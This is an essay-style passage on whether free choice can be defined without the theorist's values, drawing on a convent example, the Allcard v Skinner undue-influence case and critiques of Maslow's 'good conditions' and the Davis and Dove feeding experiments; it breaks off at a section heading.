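# Defining free choice without importing the theorist's values

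## What would it take to define free choice without importing values?

Several theories in psychology, philosophy, law and economics tie a person's good to what she would choose freely. The psychologist Abraham Maslow thought that people's choices show what they need, so long as they choose under what he called "good conditions". Some philosophers hold that a person's good is whatever she would want if she were fully informed. Judges can undo a gift that the giver did not make freely, and economists commonly infer what benefits a buyer from what he buys. To use any of these ideas, somebody has to tell free choices from unfree ones. The theorist who defines free choice and the observer who applies the definition both have opinions about how people ought to live, and terms such as "good conditions", "undue influence" and "real interests" leave plenty of room for those opinions to influence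 which choices they count as free.

Suppose a young woman decides to enter a closed religious order. She will hand over her money, take a vow of obedience and see little of her family. Her parish priest told her about the order, she has visited it several times, and she has thought about it for two years. Nobody has threatened her. One observer, who shares her faith and believes that a life of prayer is the best life, sees a calm person who knows her own mind. Another, who thinks such lives are wasted, sees a girl who grew up among believers, took advice from a man with a stake in her decision, and is about to give up deciding things for herself. The observers agree on the facts but disagree about whether she is choosing freely, and each seems to have worked backwards from an opinion about convents.

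English judges faced something close to this in 1887. In *Allcard v Skinner*, Allen (2022) recounts how Miss Allcard joined an Anglican sisterhood in 1870, gave it large sums of money and railway stock from her inheritance, left in 1879 and sued to recover the gifts in 1885. The trial judge found that she had acted with "intelligent intention" and had taken advice from her brother, a barrister. The Spectator, reporting the judgment in February 1887, called her "a free agent". The Court of Appeal gave more weight to the rule that kept sisters from seeking outside advice without the superior's consent. It presumed undue influence and held that the superior had not disproved it, though Miss Allcard still lost because she had waited too long to sue. Some of this disagreement was not about values, since the trial judge concentrated on the time when she joined, the appeal judges concentrated on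 the time of the gifts, and the appeal concerned only part of the property. Still, it isn't obvious what further fact about Miss Allcard would have made the judges agree.

### Why anyone wants a neutral definition

If free choices reveal what is good for people, the two observers could in principle settle their disagreement about convents by looking at what people choose when they are free. But they would first have to establish who is free without relying on their views about convents. Otherwise the secular observer can reason that no free woman would enter a convent, so a woman who enters is not free and her choice is no evidence that the life suits her. The believer can use the same argument to dismiss the choice of every woman who stays away, and both observers will keep the opinions they started with.

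Carter and Costella (2021), in *Grounding Equal Freedom*, discuss the same requirement in politics. Ian Carter, a political philosopher at the University of Pavia, says in the interview that liberals generally treat freedom as a standard independent of welfare, respect for property or fair distribution. He also recalls that his father found freedom defined in an East German dictionary as "the recognition of necessity". On a crude reading of that definition, a citizen who has accepted that he will never cross the border is free, and so is a nun who has accepted that she will never leave her convent.

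In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, his 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford, the political theorist Isaiah Berlin explains why defining freedom as rule by a "real" self is dangerous as well as confusing. He begins with the harmless wish to be one's own master. People know what it is like to master a passion, so they come to think of themselves as two selves, one that ought to rule and one that needs discipline. Somebody then identifies the ruling self with reason, with the person's "real" self, or even with something larger than the person, such as a church or a state. That makes it easy to coerce the actual person and claim that her real self agreed.

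Berlin does not object to all coercion for a person's own good, which he thinks may occasionally benefit her. What he calls a "monstrous impersonation" is the claim that she has *already chosen* what she would choose if she were somebody else. In a television interview of 1962, which the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty* page reproduces, he put the point more simply: "curtailing freedom isn't the same as freedom." Either side can make the move in the convent case. A father who locks his daughter in to keep her from the order can say that her real self never wanted to go. A superior can say that a sister's real self wants to stay. (According to Allen, Miss Allcard more than once expressed a wish to leave, and the superior told her that she belonged to the sisterhood for life.)

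Not every appeal to what someone would choose is tyranny in disguise. Berlin himself admits that a theorist can also justify tyranny using freedom understood as mere non-interference, by redefining the self that others must leave alone. He objects to the ideal of self-mastery on historical grounds, because people have abused it more. A claim about what someone *would* choose under good conditions, like Maslow's, coerces nobody by itself. The danger lies in who gets to decide whether the conditions are good, and in what the decider may then do to that person.

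### Three different demands

Someone who asks for a definition "without values" might want any of three things. Van der Bijl (2019) quotes and examines Carter's definitions of the first two in *Ethical detachment in defining freedom*. A *value-free* definition defines its term without using evaluative words. A *value-neutral* definition can be used without implying that one of a set of rival ethical views is better than the others. Settling disputes like the one about the convent also requires the third thing, that holders of the rival views get the same result when they apply the definition. Carter doubts that any definition could be neutral among all conceivable ethical views, so the theorist has to state which views are in the set.

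Another demand comes from work on autonomy, which means governing one's own life by motives that are one's own. Freyenhagen and O'Shea, in *Hidden Substance*, call an account of autonomy *normatively neutral* if it presupposes only values and norms that the person being assessed does or would accept. An assessor can therefore use the novice's own values, and would be treating her with some disrespect if he discounted them. Freyenhagen and O'Shea include norms because standards of evidence matter too. An observer who insists that the novice's belief in her calling rest on good evidence may well be holding her to a standard she rejects, even though he is not making a moral demand.

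A definition can satisfy one of these demands and fail another. The philosopher Hillel Steiner counts a person as unfree to do something if and only if another person's action makes it impossible for him to do it. This definition contains no evaluative words, but it isn't neutral, since anyone who thinks a threat can destroy freedom while leaving the action possible would have to give up that view to use it. John Rawls's idea of justice as equal liberty uses evaluative terms, yet people with otherwise divergent ethical theories can share it. Carter cites Felix Oppenheim's concept of social freedom as both value-free and value-neutral, because liberals and socialists can accept it while disagreeing about how to distribute freedom. Van der Bijl, however, thinks its neutrality is limited.

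A definition of freedom can be largely neutral if it says very little. Gerald MacCallum proposed that every claim about freedom relates an agent, a constraint, and something the agent might do or become. The believer and the secular observer can both accept this. The believer will then say that the novice is free from worldly distraction to serve God, and the secular observer will say that she is not free from her upbringing to consider anything else. They agree about the form of the claim but are no closer to agreeing about the novice.

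Normative neutrality comes apart from the other demands as well. Take a rule under which nobody chooses freely who has spent the past year following another person's orders. It has no evaluative word in it, and a clerk could apply it from a diary. All the same, it holds a nun to an ideal of independence that she has rejected. Now take an assessor who asks whether the novice gave her family a fair hearing. "Fair" is an evaluative word, but if she herself believes that a daughter owes her parents a fair hearing, the assessor has imposed nothing on her. (The two observers might still quarrel over whether one letter home was enough, so the question is not value-neutral between *them*.)

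The theorist's motives are a separate matter. Radoilska's *Distinguishing Value-Neutrality from Value-Independence* discusses a distinction drawn by the legal philosopher Matthew Kramer. For Kramer, a theory is value-independent if its justification rests on no ethical values. Its theses are value-neutral if one can find out whether they hold without making an ethical judgment, which is close to what Carter means by value-free. Radoilska's example is Carter's project of measuring how much freedom people have overall. It is not value-independent, because it presupposes that freedom is worth having, but one can take the measurement without asking whether the things people are free to do are any good.

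More broadly, Carter argues that a theorist may have *ethical* reasons for wanting a value-free definition. He seems to have such reasons himself, since he links his distrust of paternalism to a childhood visit to the border between the two Germanys, where his father explained that the soldier in the tower would shoot. A doctor wants an accurate thermometer because she cares about her patients, but the reading doesn't depend on how much she cares. Similarly, a theorist's love of liberty is not an objection to their definition of free choice.

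Some words may be impossible to define without values. Olsthoorn, in *Analysing Essentially Evaluative Concepts*, draws on Carter to contrast justice with freedom. Anyone who sincerely calls an arrangement just and therefore wrong has not understood the word "just", whereas a person can coherently reject freedom. If that is right, a value-free definition of "free choice" may be possible. "Good conditions" and "real interests" seem harder to define this way, since both phrases commend whatever they describe. A theorist can replace "good conditions" with a list of plain facts (enough food, no threats, a month to think it over), but someone will then ask why the theorist chose those facts.

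### A working test

One can test any proposed definition by checking whether people who disagree about what is good reach the same answer when they apply it to the same case. One gives both observers the definition and the same agreed facts about the novice, asks each separately whether she chose freely, and compares their answers. Without agreed facts, they might differ only over what the priest said to her. The observers must also disagree about the value of convent life, because two people who both despise convents could agree when applying a thoroughly biased definition.

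A definition can pass the test and still not be useful. Both observers can agree that the novice was free in Steiner's sense because nobody locked her in, but the secular observer can fairly reply that she was never worried about the novice being locked in.

In *Autonomy's Substance*, Freyenhagen argues for a rival standard: at least in liberal settings, an account of autonomy should be judged by whether reasonable people could accept the values it implies. A definition might meet that standard even if its users still disagreed about cases. But the standard depends on what counts as "reasonable", and Freyenhagen and O'Shea concede that a liberal theory that makes room only for reasonable views is no longer fully neutral.

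### Where values get in

A definition can fail the test without containing any obviously moral word. Radoilska distinguishes a narrow neutrality, which avoids only the particular value under investigation, from a wide one, which avoids all moral values. She warns that people who mistake the narrow kind for the wide kind stop looking for values too soon. Decisions about what is relevant or comparable can also carry value commitments. Her example is the American lawmakers who guaranteed equal protection in the Fourteenth Amendment and saw no conflict with racially segregated schools. She suggests this was partly because nobody looked hard enough at what the lawmakers were treating as comparable. A definition of free choice can carry such commitments in four places: the options on offer, the influences that count as distorting, the people who count as fit to choose, and the results.

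If free choice requires alternatives, a definition must say how many the novice needed and which ones. A secular observer will probably want her to have had the options of university, a job and a flat of her own. A believer can reply that a woman from a secular town who has never met a nun also chose from a short list, and that nobody calls her decision to become an accountant unfree. Counting options doesn't help much, since twenty convents are in one sense twenty options. Ronald Dworkin was at least open about the problem. He defined liberty, according to Carter's summary quoted by van der Bijl, as the possibility of doing what one could do in an ideally egalitarian society. An observer needs to know what the ideal society would offer to apply that definition.

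Influence raises the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains autonomy as living by motives that are one's own and "not the product of manipulative or distorting external forces". This requires deciding which forces distort, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* points out that upbringing and culture unavoidably shape even the values by which a person judges her other desires. Nobody is free if all upbringing distorts, but indoctrination counts as compatible with freedom if none does. The observer therefore has to decide which upbringings distort, and may well choose the ones she dislikes. Lord Justice Lindley, in the Court of Appeal, called religious influence "the most dangerous and the most powerful". The Spectator had already complained that the law was unfairly suspicious of it. Lindley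 may have been right about the psychology, but showing it would require comparing religious influence with that of fiancés, employers and political parties.

An observer can also disqualify the person who made a decision rather than the decision itself. An essay in The Philosopher argues that calling someone non-autonomous is partly a judgment of her moral standing, and recalls that Kant thought "the entire fair sex" incapable of autonomy. It raises the concern that theorists who treat oppression as a loss of autonomy will end up regarding poor women as bad judges of what should happen to them. *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy* discusses the debate over a case similar to the convent one, Marina Oshana's hypothetical "Taliban woman", who lives in Afghanistan before 2001 and accepts a life of extreme dependence out of piety. A content-neutral account of autonomy, which does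 not rule out any desire because of what is desired, gives no ground for disqualifying her merely because she wants to obey. An observer who disqualifies her for that reason has brought in a value, whether or not it is a good one.

Judgments about results are the hardest to keep out of the definition. The Spectator's *Enthusiasm and its responsibilities* quotes Lindley's view that the law of undue influence exists to save people from being victimised by others, not from their own folly. On that view, the wisdom of a gift should be irrelevant. Yet Lindley also held that a gift too large to explain by the "ordinary motives on which ordinary men act" raises a presumption of influence. A startling gift can reasonably count as evidence, since it is a reason to look harder at how it came about. But what counts as startling depends on who is judging, and in a community that praises poverty, people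 can give everything away from ordinary motives.

Allen describes an Australian case, decided in 2002, in which a Hare Krishna follower read scriptures about giving and gave her family home, worth $87,000, to the founders of a Krishna community. The founders had told her that the gift was too large and that she had misunderstood the teaching. The judge found no sign of exploitation but held that the gift was not fully voluntary, and gave heavy weight to its size and improvidence. Someone who shared the donor's beliefs would ask for other evidence that she had not meant it.

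## What did Maslow mean by good conditions, and are his own values in the definition?

Maslow saw that someone might accuse him of reading his own values into human nature. In an appendix to *Religions, Values, and Peak-Experiences*, he describes two weak tendencies in every person, one towards growth and one towards regression, meaning retreat out of fear, hostility or laziness. He thinks teachers, therapists, spouses and parents should side with growth. Then he asks why this isn't "just a covert smuggling in of the arbitrary, concealed values of the therapist".

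Maslow's answer relies on his hierarchy of needs and his idea of self-actualization. The hierarchy has food and other bodily needs at the bottom, followed by safety, then belonging and love, then esteem. People who have largely satisfied these needs can turn to self-actualization, which means making full use of their talents and capacities. Maslow uses "growth" to mean movement toward self-actualization.

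Maslow mostly answers by predicting that anyone who could see all the likely consequences of growing and of regressing, and who chose freely between them under good conditions, would choose growth. He says that growth benefits people in terms of their own "biological values", and his long list of benefits runs from freedom from pain and insomnia to sexual prowess, good hair and more peak experiences (his name for moments of ecstasy or awe). Both observers of the convent would value a good night's sleep, but the novice might well remove sexual prowess from the list, and nobody could show from her biology that she was wrong to.

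Maslow also argues from what he calls the "best specimen". He thinks one can pick out the most fully developed human being just as a zookeeper can pick out the most tigerish tiger. Growth then means becoming more like that person. But the most typical tiger may not be the healthiest, and with people the judge also has to decide which human characteristics matter most. A religious believer, for example, may pick a saint because they consider the capacity for worship the most human characteristic.

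That leaves the prediction about choice, which is supposed to hold only under good conditions. If Maslow can describe those conditions without first deciding what people ought to choose, he can answer the charge that he built his own values into the definition.

### The definition, clause by clause

Maslow defines good conditions as a good situation for free choice. The organism has plenty of everything it might "need or choose or prefer", and no external constraint pushes it towards one option over another. Habit, conditioning and "extrinsic and (biologically) arbitrary cultural evaluations" have not already settled its choice. It gets no extrinsic reward or punishment for choosing one way. The options are close together in space and time, and the organism has enough time to choose. Maslow says that its preferences in such a situation reveal its inborn nature, and he assumes that they therefore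 reveal its needs. The definition fits the experiments he had in mind, in which animals and infants picked their own food.

The two observers can apply parts of this definition to the novice without much trouble. Nobody locked her in or dragged her to the convent. They might disagree about how much time is "enough", but once they settle on a period, they can check whether she had that long.

Availability is harder to settle. A tray can hold every food that a chick might want, but no town can offer every life that a woman might want, so the observers are back to arguing over which options she needed. More options wouldn't solve this, because the novice has only one life, and entering the convent rules out marriage however many husbands are available. Some options even depend on giving something up. Underwood (1975), in *Freedom and Dignity in A. H. Maslow's Philosophy of the Person*, gathers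 Maslow's scattered remarks on free choice and reports that he saw no real choice where a person is afraid or has to give up her security. By that rule, the novice may have no real choice, since she is about to hand over all her money. The secular observer will find the rule sensible, while the believer will ask why giving something up should make the choice less her own.

The ban on extrinsic rewards leads to similar arguments. A salary is clearly an extrinsic reward, so under the ban, people who choose accountancy for the money don't choose it freely. A secular observer will say that heaven is also a reward, promised to the novice by the Church, but for the believer, union with God is the purpose of the religious life and no more extrinsic to it than music is to a musician's life.

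The clause about habit and culture causes most of the trouble. Maslow excludes only those cultural evaluations that are biologically arbitrary, so an observer needs to know which of the novice's beliefs have a basis in human biology. *Self-Actualizing People*, his study of unusually healthy people, shows how he sorts them himself. He reports that such people stop worrying about whether to play cards, dance, wear short dresses, cover their heads in church, or eat certain meats on certain days, and he calls such problems "sick-man-created". A woman who keeps a fast because she thinks God commands it would disagree, and Maslow can't refute her from biology, since people can be healthy whether or not they eat meat on Fridays.

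If the observers dropped the word "arbitrary" and excluded all past learning, their rule would be stricter than Maslow's. A newborn could still choose between milk and water, but the novice could not make her choice, because she would have no language, no idea of God and no notion of what an accountant does. (The philosopher Richard Brandt later drew up a similar list of influences to exclude.) Maslow himself wanted choosers to be well informed. In an unpublished essay of October 1966, quoted in Scientific American's *There Is No One Way to Live a Good Life*, he says that good conditions for choosing require full access to information, and freedom from fear and social pressure. But people get their information from parents, teachers and newspapers, which rarely pass on facts without opinions.

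Maslow's treatment of wine, as Underwood describes it, has the same problem. Someone who has always drunk cheap wine may prefer it only out of habit. To weaken the habit, Maslow would give her a series of wines, from the cheapest to the most expensive, and he predicts that most people will eventually agree with the connoisseurs. But tasting the series is also a way of getting used to expensive wine. If her taste changes, the tasting may have removed an old habit or given her a new one, and her agreement with the connoisseurs doesn't show which. An experimenter would learn more by also having some connoisseurs drink cheap wine for a month, to see whether any of them come to prefer it.

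### Bad choosers, neurotics and children

Maslow admits that his account is only "mostly true". He says that several species have good and bad choosers, and that a few human babies get sick when they can choose for themselves. To call any of them bad choosers, he needs a standard other than their choices. For babies that standard is health, which hardly anyone disputes.

For adults it is less obvious. Underwood cites a passage in which Maslow suggests making the less effective supervisors in a business lead the way the more effective ones freely choose to. Underwood adds that Maslow presumably expected them to prefer the better method once they had tried it. If they don't, Maslow could let them go back to their old ways, admit that the conditions were wrong, or refuse to call their choice free. If he always does one of the last two, no supervisor can ever count as evidence against him.

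Another of his exceptions makes this kind of escape easy. He says that habit, cultural conditioning, neurosis and illness can readily destroy a person's wisdom in choosing. An observer who dislikes a choice can nearly always find one of these in the chooser's past. A diagnosis of neurosis would be fairer if it rested on something other than the disputed choice, such as panic attacks. But Maslow thinks the neurotic is "cognitively wrong" as well as sick, because she perceives the world less accurately than healthy people do. An atheist who accepted this could diagnose nuns as neurotic because of their religious beliefs.

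Maslow considers children perhaps the most important exception. They don't choose discipline, restraint or delay, even where these are "good for them", and he concludes that free choice is wise mostly about the present moment. The standard here plainly comes from the adults. It also varies with the society, since Maslow says that living in the moment may be no handicap in a simple, preliterate society but is a terrible one in a technologically advanced one. So the discipline a child needs depends on the life that adults expect her to lead. She may thank them later, but that wouldn't show they chose the right standard, because a girl brought up for the convent might have been just as grateful for an upbringing that prepared her for accountancy exams, and vice versa.

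Maslow adds "benevolent elders" to the good conditions because children depend on adults, and "brotherly others" who do their share of society's work. He also adds safety, belonging, love and respect, since people need these and can get them only from other people, and a good culture, which supplies all of this. He says these additions don't require changing the original description.

That is hard to accept. Elders who teach a child restraint instill choices through habit and cultural evaluation, which the original description rules out. Love and respect often depend on what a person chooses, so they act as rewards and punishments. The novice's family would avoid this only if they loved her just as much inside the convent as outside it.

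The additions also give the two observers more to disagree about. The believer may see the parish priest as a benevolent elder, while the secular observer may see him as a man looking for recruits. The believer can also argue that the convent provides good conditions better than anywhere else the novice could live, since it offers her safety, companionship, older women to depend on and a strict division of labour. The secular observer will reply that Maslow didn't mean affection in return for obedience, and he is probably reading Maslow correctly.

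### When a circular definition does harm

Maslow wanted to watch free choices to find out what people need. But if people's choices count as free only after their needs are met, he must already know what those needs are.

He comes close to admitting this. Bad conditions, he remarks in brackets, "can also be defined circularly" as conditions in which people can satisfy their lower needs only by giving up satisfaction of their higher ones. If a poet has to sell her desk to buy bread, her conditions are bad by this definition, provided that writing poetry meets a higher need than eating does. But if the need is called higher because people turn to poetry under good conditions, the argument is circular.

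Some circles are harmless. In the 1966 essay Maslow compared therapists to "horticulturists", so consider a gardener who calls soil good if roses thrive in it. "Roses thrive in good soil" is then true whatever happens. Still, she can look at the soils where her roses have thrived, notice that they all drain well, and define good soil by its drainage from then on. Now the next rose can prove her wrong. The circle does harm if a rose dies in well-drained soil and she decides that the soil can't have been good after all. In the same way, Maslow's claim that people choose growth under good conditions becomes empty if an observer decides whether the conditions were good by looking at whether the person grew. (The gardener has a further advantage, which is that nobody argues about what a thriving rose looks like.)

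Kohn (1999), in *A Look at Maslow's "Basic Propositions"*, poses a dilemma about Maslow's claim that it is good for people to be what they really are. If Maslow means that this is true by definition, he has proved nothing. If he means that science has found it to be true, he must have a separate standard of what is good. Kohn thinks that Maslow's qualifications reveal this standard, since elsewhere Maslow relies on "conditions that we have learned to call good" and on the choices of "sound adults". This criticism is fair to those phrases but less fair to the clauses about constraint and time, which an observer can check before knowing what the person chose.

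Maslow did not always protect his theory from counterexamples. In an interview from the winter of 1968–69, which Scientific American also quotes, he said he had come to know people who "had everything", psychologically speaking, but were unhappy and didn't know their way. He responded by distinguishing people who are "merely healthy" from "transcenders", who mostly have peak experiences, rather than insisting that the unhappy people's needs must have been unsatisfied.

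### Does therapy uncover values or teach them?

Maslow's best defence comes from what he calls uncovering therapy, in which the therapist tries to help a patient discover her own tastes, vocation and values. In the 1966 essay he described the aim as making a rose into a good rose rather than a lily. He says the personal values that emerge differ from the therapist's so often that the process can't be indoctrination.

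The argument has some force, because we would expect a therapist who brings her own values into treatment to produce patients who resemble her. But Maslow gives no figures in the appendix, and he may have been looking at the wrong differences. A therapist might love opera and city life, while her patients go off to keep bees or raise large families. She hasn't passed on her tastes, but she may have taught every one of them that a person should follow her own path whatever her family thinks. The beekeeper may differ from her therapist because she learned that lesson. If a novice came to this therapist with doubts about obedience, the same lesson might soon lead her to leave the convent.

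To test Maslow's defence, researchers could measure the values of patients and therapists before treatment, including their views on obedience, religion and duty to family. They would then randomly assign the patients to therapists with opposing views. Interviewers who did not know which therapist each patient had seen would measure the patients' values after treatment and again some years later. If patients moved towards their own therapist's values more than towards those of the other therapists, that would count against the defence. The researchers would also need an untreated group, because comparing the therapists' patients with each other would not reveal the effect of a value that all the therapists shared, such as independence.

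Even a favourable result would show only that the patients didn't get their values from their therapists. They might have picked them up from parents or films long before, whereas Maslow's argument requires that the values express an inborn nature.

### How Maslow chose his healthy people

Much of what Maslow believed about growth came from studying people he considered self-actualizing. He started from a corrected version of the ordinary or "folk" idea of such a person, chose one group high in self-actualization and another low in it, and studied both. He used what he learned to revise the definition, dropped and added subjects to fit it, and repeated the process. He thought this could turn a vague idea into a scientific one. He said such research involved "lifting oneself by one's axiological bootstraps" (axiology is the theory of value), and he apologised to readers who insisted on conventional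 sampling and reliability.

Maslow's first clinical definition of self-actualization excluded people with neuroses, psychoses and similar disorders, and required positive signs that a person was making full use of their talents. He counted Thomas Jefferson and Abraham Lincoln "in his last years" as fairly sure cases, and Albert Einstein, Eleanor Roosevelt and Spinoza among the highly probable ones. Living candidates tended to freeze up or laugh when they heard what the research was about, so he studied them "almost surreptitiously". Compton (2018) adds in *Self-Actualization Myths* that Maslow screened 3,000 college students and found only one he could use immediately.

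Repeated revision can make a definition more consistent without correcting a bias in the starting point. If most of the people in the first group care little about convention, the revised definition will probably include that trait, and the next selection will favour people who have it. Some of the results were also built into the selection criteria. Every subject had to feel safe, loved and respected, and to have worked out a religious or philosophical position, so it isn't surprising that the group turned out to be calm about life's big questions.

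Maslow dropped the demand for perfection because nobody met it, and he reports that his subjects could be boring, stubborn, vain and occasionally ruthless. But he tends to treat even the ruthlessness as a sign of strength. One of his examples is a woman whose decisiveness in divorcing a man she didn't love looked almost ruthless. A psychologist who thought marriage vows were binding might have moved her to the other group.

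Someone with different heroes could test Maslow's procedure by repeating it. The believer could start with Teresa of Ávila and Francis of Assisi and revise her definition as many times as he did. If it came to resemble his, that would be some evidence that the method can correct for the initial choice of heroes. If it ended with obedience and prayer near the top, the method would have given each of them a careful description of the people they already admired.

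### The critics and Compton's reply

M. Brewster Smith, himself a humanistic psychologist, made nearly the same objection in 1973. Kohn quotes his view that Maslow's list of healthy traits spells out an "implicit conception of the fully human" and is not an empirical description. Smith said he liked Maslow's values but that this was beside the point, and concluded that "our biology cannot be made to carry our ethics as Maslow would have it". This seems right as a criticism of how Maslow chose his subjects. It doesn't quite refute Maslow's prediction about free choice, since someone with strong values can still make a correct prediction.

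Kohn also quotes Allan Buss, who argued in 1979 that a theory that directs attention to individual development and away from society helps keep society as it is. A psychologist who looks into the novice's childhood and possible neuroses may never ask whether a woman in her town can find a decent job. Maslow had noticed this gap, since he calls in the appendix for a comparative study of healthy cultures, but he doesn't say there what such a study would have to change.

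Another critic, Geller, complained in 1982 of Maslow's "atomistic view of the self". Maslow describes his healthiest subjects as independent of other people's good opinion and even of their affection. Somebody who thinks a good life consists mainly of ties to others would not call that growth. Pearson and Podeschi, in *Humanism and individualism*, discuss Marxist critics who go further and deny that a person has any self apart from society. If they are right, taking away cultural conditioning leaves no inner nature to do the choosing. Maslow answered that culture and biology are both necessary to human nature but neither is sufficient. That is sensible, but it doesn't help an observer decide how much of the novice's wish to obey comes from each.

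Compton largely accepts the charge that Maslow picked people who matched his own ideal. He thinks this may have been unavoidable, because every theory of well-being rests on value judgments, and he would rather ask whether a researcher has stated his values openly. He also points out that many societies admire Maslow's heroes, and that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights contains many of the same values. Such agreement could make a definition value-neutral among the people who share it, but the observers could both accept every article of the Declaration and still disagree about whether the novice is wasting her life. Compton concedes that Maslow's theory assumes a Western ideal of the self-directed individual, which is much of what the observers are arguing about.

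Compton also cites research in which people who score high on self-actualization scales do well on other measures of mental health. Several of those measures draw on the work of psychologists with ideals similar to Maslow's, including Carl Rogers and Alfred Adler, so the scores may correlate partly because the questions are similar.

Compton and Kohn hold similar views on openness. Kohn objects to value judgments about what people should be like only when they are presented as facts about what people are like. By that standard, Maslow did well when he wrote about his axiological bootstraps but less well when he counted good hair among a person's biological values.

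Compton is less convincing about readers who find the theory elitist. Maslow called self-actualizing people "more fully human" and others "less evolved persons", and Compton suggests that some critics are reacting out of envy or defensiveness. Fradera (2018), in *There are a lot of myths and misconceptions about Abraham Maslow*, disagrees and blames Maslow's language. Compton's suggestion is uncomfortably like explaining the novice's choice by her neurosis. Envy or defensiveness may motivate a particular critic, but we would still have to check whether the criticism is correct.

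## Did the feeding experiments show that free choosers choose what is good for them?

Maslow based much of his confidence in free choice on two feeding experiments, one with human infants and one with chicks. Food should be the easiest case for his theory, since a doctor can check afterwards whether an infant is healthy.

### Davis's infants

Clara Davis, an American paediatrician, began letting infants choose their own diets in Cleveland in 1926 and later continued the work in Chicago, according to Discover's *Are We Born Craving a Balanced Diet?* Doctors at the time prescribed exactly what children should eat, and many children refused to eat it. Davis suspected that children's own appetites would guide them better. Over six years she took in fifteen newly weaned infants between six and eleven months old, many of them the children of teenage mothers or of widows who couldn't support them.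 She chose that age because infants that young had never tasted ordinary food or picked up older people's opinions of it. They therefore came closer than any adult could to meeting Maslow's condition about habit and culture.

At each meal a nurse set out a selection from a list of 33 or 34 plain foods (accounts differ), each in its own dish. The list included milk, eggs, fruit, vegetables, cereals, fish, beef, liver, brains and bone marrow. The Last Word on Nothing's *Here’s What Happened When a Doctor Fed Infants Whatever They Wanted* quotes the nurses' orders "to sit quietly by, spoon in hand, and make no motion". If an infant reached for or pointed to a dish, the nurse took up a spoonful and fed it to him if he opened his mouth. She was not to comment on his choice.

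No two infants ate alike. One breakfast was liver and a pint of orange juice, and one supper was eggs, bananas and milk. Gizmodo's *Babies at a Banquet* adds that the children loved bone marrow and didn't much like pineapple or any of the vegetables. The staff recorded what each child ate and spilled, tracked height and weight, and regularly tested their blood and X-rayed their bones. Four had arrived seriously underweight and five had rickets, a softening of the bones usually caused by a lack of vitamin D. Davis reported in 1939 that "all throve".

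The best-known free chooser in the feeding experiments was a boy with rickets. Davis put a small glass of cod liver oil, which is rich in vitamin D, on his tray. UCLA's *Classics in Eating Research* quotes her report that he drank it "irregularly and in varying amounts" until his blood tests and X-rays were normal, and then never took it again. He may not have needed the oil, though, because Discover reports that the other four infants with rickets recovered without it. Davis also said that the children's tastes changed unpredictably, so it isn't very surprising that he stopped drinking it after some months. A better test of whether infants' bodies know what they need would be to offer the same glass to healthy infants and see whether they drank less of it. In any case, Davis put the oil on the tray because she already knew that it cured rickets.

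### How much did the menu do?

Davis said openly that the experiment's "trick" was the list of foods. It contained nothing canned or processed (Hektoen International, 2024). Doctors generally considered everything on it wholesome, so any mistakes the infants made would be "too trivial and too easily compensated for" to matter. She concluded that adults should decide which foods to offer young children, and the children should decide how much of each to eat.

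Davis did not compare her fifteen infants with one fed dishes picked at random from the same menu. Such an infant would probably have done well too. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the children were healthy because they chose well or because it was hard to eat badly from that menu. A bad diet was possible, since a child who ate only eggs and cereal would eventually have developed scurvy. No child ate anything like that, which is some evidence that infants like variety, but an infant can like variety without being able to sense vitamins.

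Davis wanted to run a second experiment offering natural foods alongside processed versions of them, but she lost her funding in the Depression. *Development of food choice during infancy* points out that nobody knows what her infants would have eaten if ice-cream, jelly and cakes had been available. It also cites a 1976 experiment on rats, which keep a steady weight on laboratory chow but became massively obese when researchers added supermarket foods. The rats were as free as before, and arguably freer, because they had more to choose from.

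The surviving data are also limited. Davis collected tens of thousands of daily food records, but she published detailed figures for only three infants, in 1928, and the rest of the records have disappeared. Story and Brown (1987), in *Do young children instinctively know what to eat?*, recalculated the three infants' nutrient intake and found that it comfortably exceeded the 1980 American recommended amounts, except possibly for iron.

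The evidence that young children can at least regulate how much they eat is weaker than it first seemed. In *The Variability of Young Children's Energy Intake*, Birch, Johnson and colleagues (1991) measured everything that fifteen children aged two to five ate on six days. The calories in a given meal or snack varied by about 34 percent around the child's average for it, while the daily total varied by only about 10 percent. They inferred that children make up for a big meal by eating less at the next. In 2010, James Hanley and Jennifer Hutcheon simulated children whose meals had no influence on each other, and the daily totals still came out much steadier than the meals, because large and small meals partly cancel out by chance. If a child eats six equal-sized meals a day and each varies independently by 34 percent, the total will vary by 34 divided by the square root of six, or about 14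 percent. Chance would then account for most of the drop from 34 to 10 percent, leaving much less to explain by the child's appetite.

### Dove's good and bad choosers

The phrases "good choosers" and "bad choosers" come from W. F. Dove's 1935 study of Rhode Island Red chicks. Dove let the chicks choose their own food and kept regrouping them by how fast they grew. He then fed the diet the best growers had chosen to random groups of chicks. These chicks grew faster than the average chick that chose its own food, but not as fast as the best growers.

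This is a strange result to cite in favour of free choice, because the average chick did better when Dove took the choice away. It supports the narrower idea that some choosers can show what is good for the others, but somebody has to pick out the right choosers first.

It is less clear why the random groups fell short of the best growers. Perhaps the best growers' diet suited them better than it suited other chicks. But they may also have been stronger chicks that would have grown quickly on almost any diet, or some of them may have grown quickly by chance during those few weeks. Dove could have tested the first explanation by giving half of the best growers their group's average diet instead of a choice, and seeing whether their growth slowed.

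Dove avoided one problem that troubled Maslow. He could measure how fast a chick was growing without knowing what it had eaten, so his judgment of which chicks chose badly didn't depend on his opinion of their food. Underwood reads Maslow as wanting to do something similar with people, by first identifying strong and autonomous individuals and then observing their preferences. But Underwood finds that Maslow's description of self-actualization mixes criteria for autonomy with substantive values, so a person could count as autonomous partly because of what they value.

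Still, somebody had to choose growth as the standard. It suits a poultry farmer who wants heavy birds, but someone who keeps a hen as a pet might rank chicks by how long they live, and the two rankings needn't agree. *The Long Fox Memorial Lecture*, an early medical lecture on diet, used a less independent standard. The speaker marvelled that pigs choose the feeds "which swine herdsmen have long since approved of as best". The herdsmen may well have been right, but the speaker was judging the pigs' choices by whether they matched the herdsmen's opinion.

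Bad choosing seems to be partly inherited, but it can also depend on how the experiment is set up. *Feed intake in chickens* describes experiments with feeds that contained different amounts of methionine, an amino acid that chicks need. Chicks of one genetic line consistently chose the richest feed after a period of deficiency, while those of another line never told the feeds apart. *Food preferences in farm animals* recounts a 1990 experiment in which birds short of methionine took 68 percent of their food from the better dish, enough to balance their diet, when it stayed in the same place for 36 days. When the experimenters swapped the dishes every three days, the figure fell to 58 percent.

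### The wisdom of the body since then

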